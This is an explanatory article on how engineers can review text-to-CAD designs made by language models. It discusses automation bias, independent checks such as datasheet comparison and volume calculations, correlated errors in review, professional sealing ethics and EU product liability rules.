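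Some evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias when the task matches their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to care about the task. All four studies without the bias had experts doing tasks that matched their work, and the three other studies of that kind found a weaker effect. However, the results with radiologists and doctors suggest that expertise isn't always enough to prevent the bias.

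An engineer can settle a hole's diameter by measuring it, whereas a mammogram can remain ambiguous even to an expert radiologist. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. This should apply to hole diameters, but much less to an assumed load. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If reviewers have to export a file and open another program to measure a hole, they will probably leave many holes unmeasured.

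Warnings about individual cases can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of them faulty. Half the doctors also received the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A CAD tool could give similar warnings, but they would have to indicate which parts are likely to be bad. In the experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues, disagreement among three roles played by one model was not a sign of a bad part. The doctors' traffic light used models from three families, which may be why it worked better.

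### Reviewing a motor mount

Suppose a language model designs an aluminium plate to hold a NEMA 17 motor, a common size in 3D printers. The motor has four threaded M3 holes in a square, 31 mm apart, but the design puts the plate's holes 32 mm apart.

Before opening the design, a good reviewer looks up the motor's datasheet and writes down the expected dimensions: 31 mm between holes, 3.4 mm holes for the screws, and a central opening wider than the 22 mm raised ring on the motor's face. If they then measure 32 mm between holes in the design, they can see that it differs from the datasheet. They also measure the real motor if it is available.

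The tool should also list its assumptions, including every number that wasn't in the request and where that number came from. An entry such as "hole spacing 32 mm, typical value" helps the reviewer see which values to check. A model may leave assumptions off the list, so the reviewer should compare the list with the program. Any important number that appears in neither the request nor the list needs an explanation.

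Section views should pass through the axis of every hole and through every internal space. The reviewer can also do an independent calculation, working from the request rather than the program. The 80 × 50 × 8 mm plate from earlier, with two 5.5 mm through holes, should have a volume of

80 × 50 × 8 − 2 × π × 2.75² × 8 ≈ 31,620 mm³

The version whose holes stop after 5 mm has a volume of about 31,762 mm³. The difference is under half a percent, but the kernel's figure is exact, so any difference beyond rounding means something is wrong.

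Then the reviewer changes one dimension and predicts what should happen. If the plate becomes 12 mm thick, its through holes should become 12 mm deep. This test is worthwhile even with the best current models. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on six kinds of CAD task and found recurring errors in freeform shapes, how dimensions depend on one another, and how parts fit together. It concluded that professional verification is still necessary.

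The reviewer of a load-bearing part should ask what happens when the force comes from another direction. Taaffe, in *Trust but Verify*, suggests adding a sideways force of about 10% of the main load, because an optimiser may have removed all the material that doesn't resist the load it was given. He also recommends involving people from manufacturing and quality control, and recording the reason for each approval. His employer, CoLab, sells software for such reviews, but the advice is sensible even without the software.

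*First-article inspection* means measuring the first finished part before making the rest. As the bracket with 11 mm holes showed, an inspector who compares the part only with its CAD model can approve a part that repeats the model's mistake. The inspector should check the part against the original request and the datasheet, then screw the plate to a real motor.

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation model design and check certificate* formalizes this division of work. The designer confirms having checked their own calculations, and a separate checker confirms that the input data are accurate and complete, that the methods suit the problem, and that the results are consistent with the inputs.

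### How many wrong parts remain?

Engineers have studied checking for decades, but reliable figures for how often it catches errors are scarce. *Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) compared self-checking, independent detailed checking and a quick overview. The self-checking data came from students rechecking their own exam answers; the other data came from surveys of practising engineers. An earlier survey, *Human Error in Structural Reliability IV*, had practising engineers check wind-load calculations containing planted errors. It compared detection with error size and time spent checking, and found the existing mathematical models too simple.

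The following calculation therefore uses assumed rates. Suppose 200 of 1,000 designs are wrong, measurement catches 80% of the wrong ones, and a reviewer working alone would catch 75%. The reviewer's rate matches a rule of thumb in *The Checker*, a chapter of a drafting textbook (Hanifan, 2015), that a competent checker can find 75% of errors in less than half an hour.

Measurement leaves 40 wrong parts. If the reviewer catches 75% of those, ten remain:

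200 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 10

This multiplication assumes that errors missed by measurement are no harder for the reviewer to find than other errors. Suppose 30 of the 200 wrong parts have a mistake in the specification itself, such as a hole spacing that the language model invented. Measurement and review both compare the parts with that specification, so all 30 pass both checks.

Each check can still have the same overall success rate as before. Measurement misses 40 wrong parts, made up of these 30 and ten others. The reviewer alone would miss 50, made up of the same 30 and 20 others. Among the 170 parts with other mistakes, the expected number that both miss is

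170 × (10/170) × (20/170) ≈ 1.2

The total is therefore about 31 wrong parts instead of ten.

| Assumption | Wrong after measurement | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewer relaxes after a pass and catches only 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 30 parts share a wrong specification | 40 | 31 |
| Same, but the reviewer checks datasheets and finds 20 of the 30 | 40 | 11 |

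In the third case, a second reviewer with the same specification would remove only about one more part. Asking the customer or opening the datasheet would do far more. *Error Control in Member Design*, a simulation of how engineers design and check a steel rafter, found that two separate checks are often enough to virtually eliminate structural failures from human error. That finding may not apply to a bracket, for the same reason, because the reviewers may have only a one-line prompt to check it against instead of the established design rules that exist for a rafter.

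Errors can coincide even when the specification is right. Ganssle (2018), in *On N-Version Programming*, describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program from one set of requirements. In a million tests of each version, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Some cases are hard for everybody, and the inside of a part may be hard for both software and people.

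Reviewers also reject good parts. In this example they see 800 correct parts and 40 wrong ones. If they reject 5% of the correct parts, they send back 40 good parts, more than the 30 wrong ones they catch in the independent case.

### Every part, or the dangerous ones?

Reviewing 1,000 designs for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. If only 100 of the designs could injure someone or ruin an expensive batch, a company could spend three hours on each of those and five minutes on each of the others, for a total of 375 hours. The riskier designs would get six times as much attention, and the whole review would take a quarter less time.

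The danger lies in misjudging which parts need careful review. The plastic elbow in the light aircraft was only a small piece of air ducting, so size and complexity are poor guides. It is better to consider what would happen if the part broke, softened or came loose.

The company should also give a full review to a random sample of the parts it considers harmless. If reviewers examine 60 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that a full review would find errors in no more than 5% of the group. If they find errors in several, five minutes per part isn't enough.

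### The engineer's signature

In the United States, some engineering documents need the seal of a licensed professional engineer. Case 24-2 in the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an engineer who used unfamiliar AI software to draft plans for groundwater infrastructure and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The society's ethics board decided that the engineer acted acceptably in using the software but unethically in sealing the plans without proper control over the work.

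The board relied on *responsible charge*, which requires an engineer to take part in the design from start to finish. Reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them doesn't qualify. This requirement fits poorly with the easiest text-to-CAD workflow, which is to type a request and inspect the result. To stay in responsible charge, an engineer would have to set the requirements and constraints, question the choices in the generated design and understand the outcome.

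State licensing boards take a similar position. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors permits AI software but holds licensees responsible for everything they sign and seal. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from North Carolina's board, goes further. It says the engineer must be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program" and should keep detailed records of inputs, outputs and validation. An engineer could easily meet this standard for an L-bracket, but doing so would take much more work for a part that an agent had reshaped through dozens of simulations. Many people who design products never seal a drawing, so these rules don't cover them.

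### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with compensation for people harmed by defective products. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so no court has applied it to a language model's design yet.

Liability under the Directive doesn't depend on fault. If a company sells a shelf bracket that breaks and injures someone, it can be liable even if an engineer reviewed the design carefully. Review lowers the chance of an accident, but it isn't a defence in itself. The test is whether the bracket was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A bracket that merely doesn't fit its bolts may be useless but not defective in this sense.

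The Directive also treats software and digital manufacturing files as products. Its introductory recitals give nearly the same case as an example. If a defective CAD file is used to 3D-print an object that causes harm, there should be liability if someone developed or supplied the file commercially. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers of their software. But the recitals exclude "the mere source code of software", and a CadQuery program is source code that also defines a part. Courts may have to decide whether to treat such a program as source code or as a digital manufacturing file.

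The Directive doesn't cover free, open-source software if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for the resulting harm.

Vendors' terms of service often make customers responsible for checking output. These terms may matter in a dispute between a vendor and a business customer, but under the Directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Whether AI needs its own liability rules is still disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing back such rules.

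The Directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not purely financial loss or damage to property used only for work. If a wrong hole spacing forces a workshop to scrap 200 plates, its contracts and national law determine who pays.
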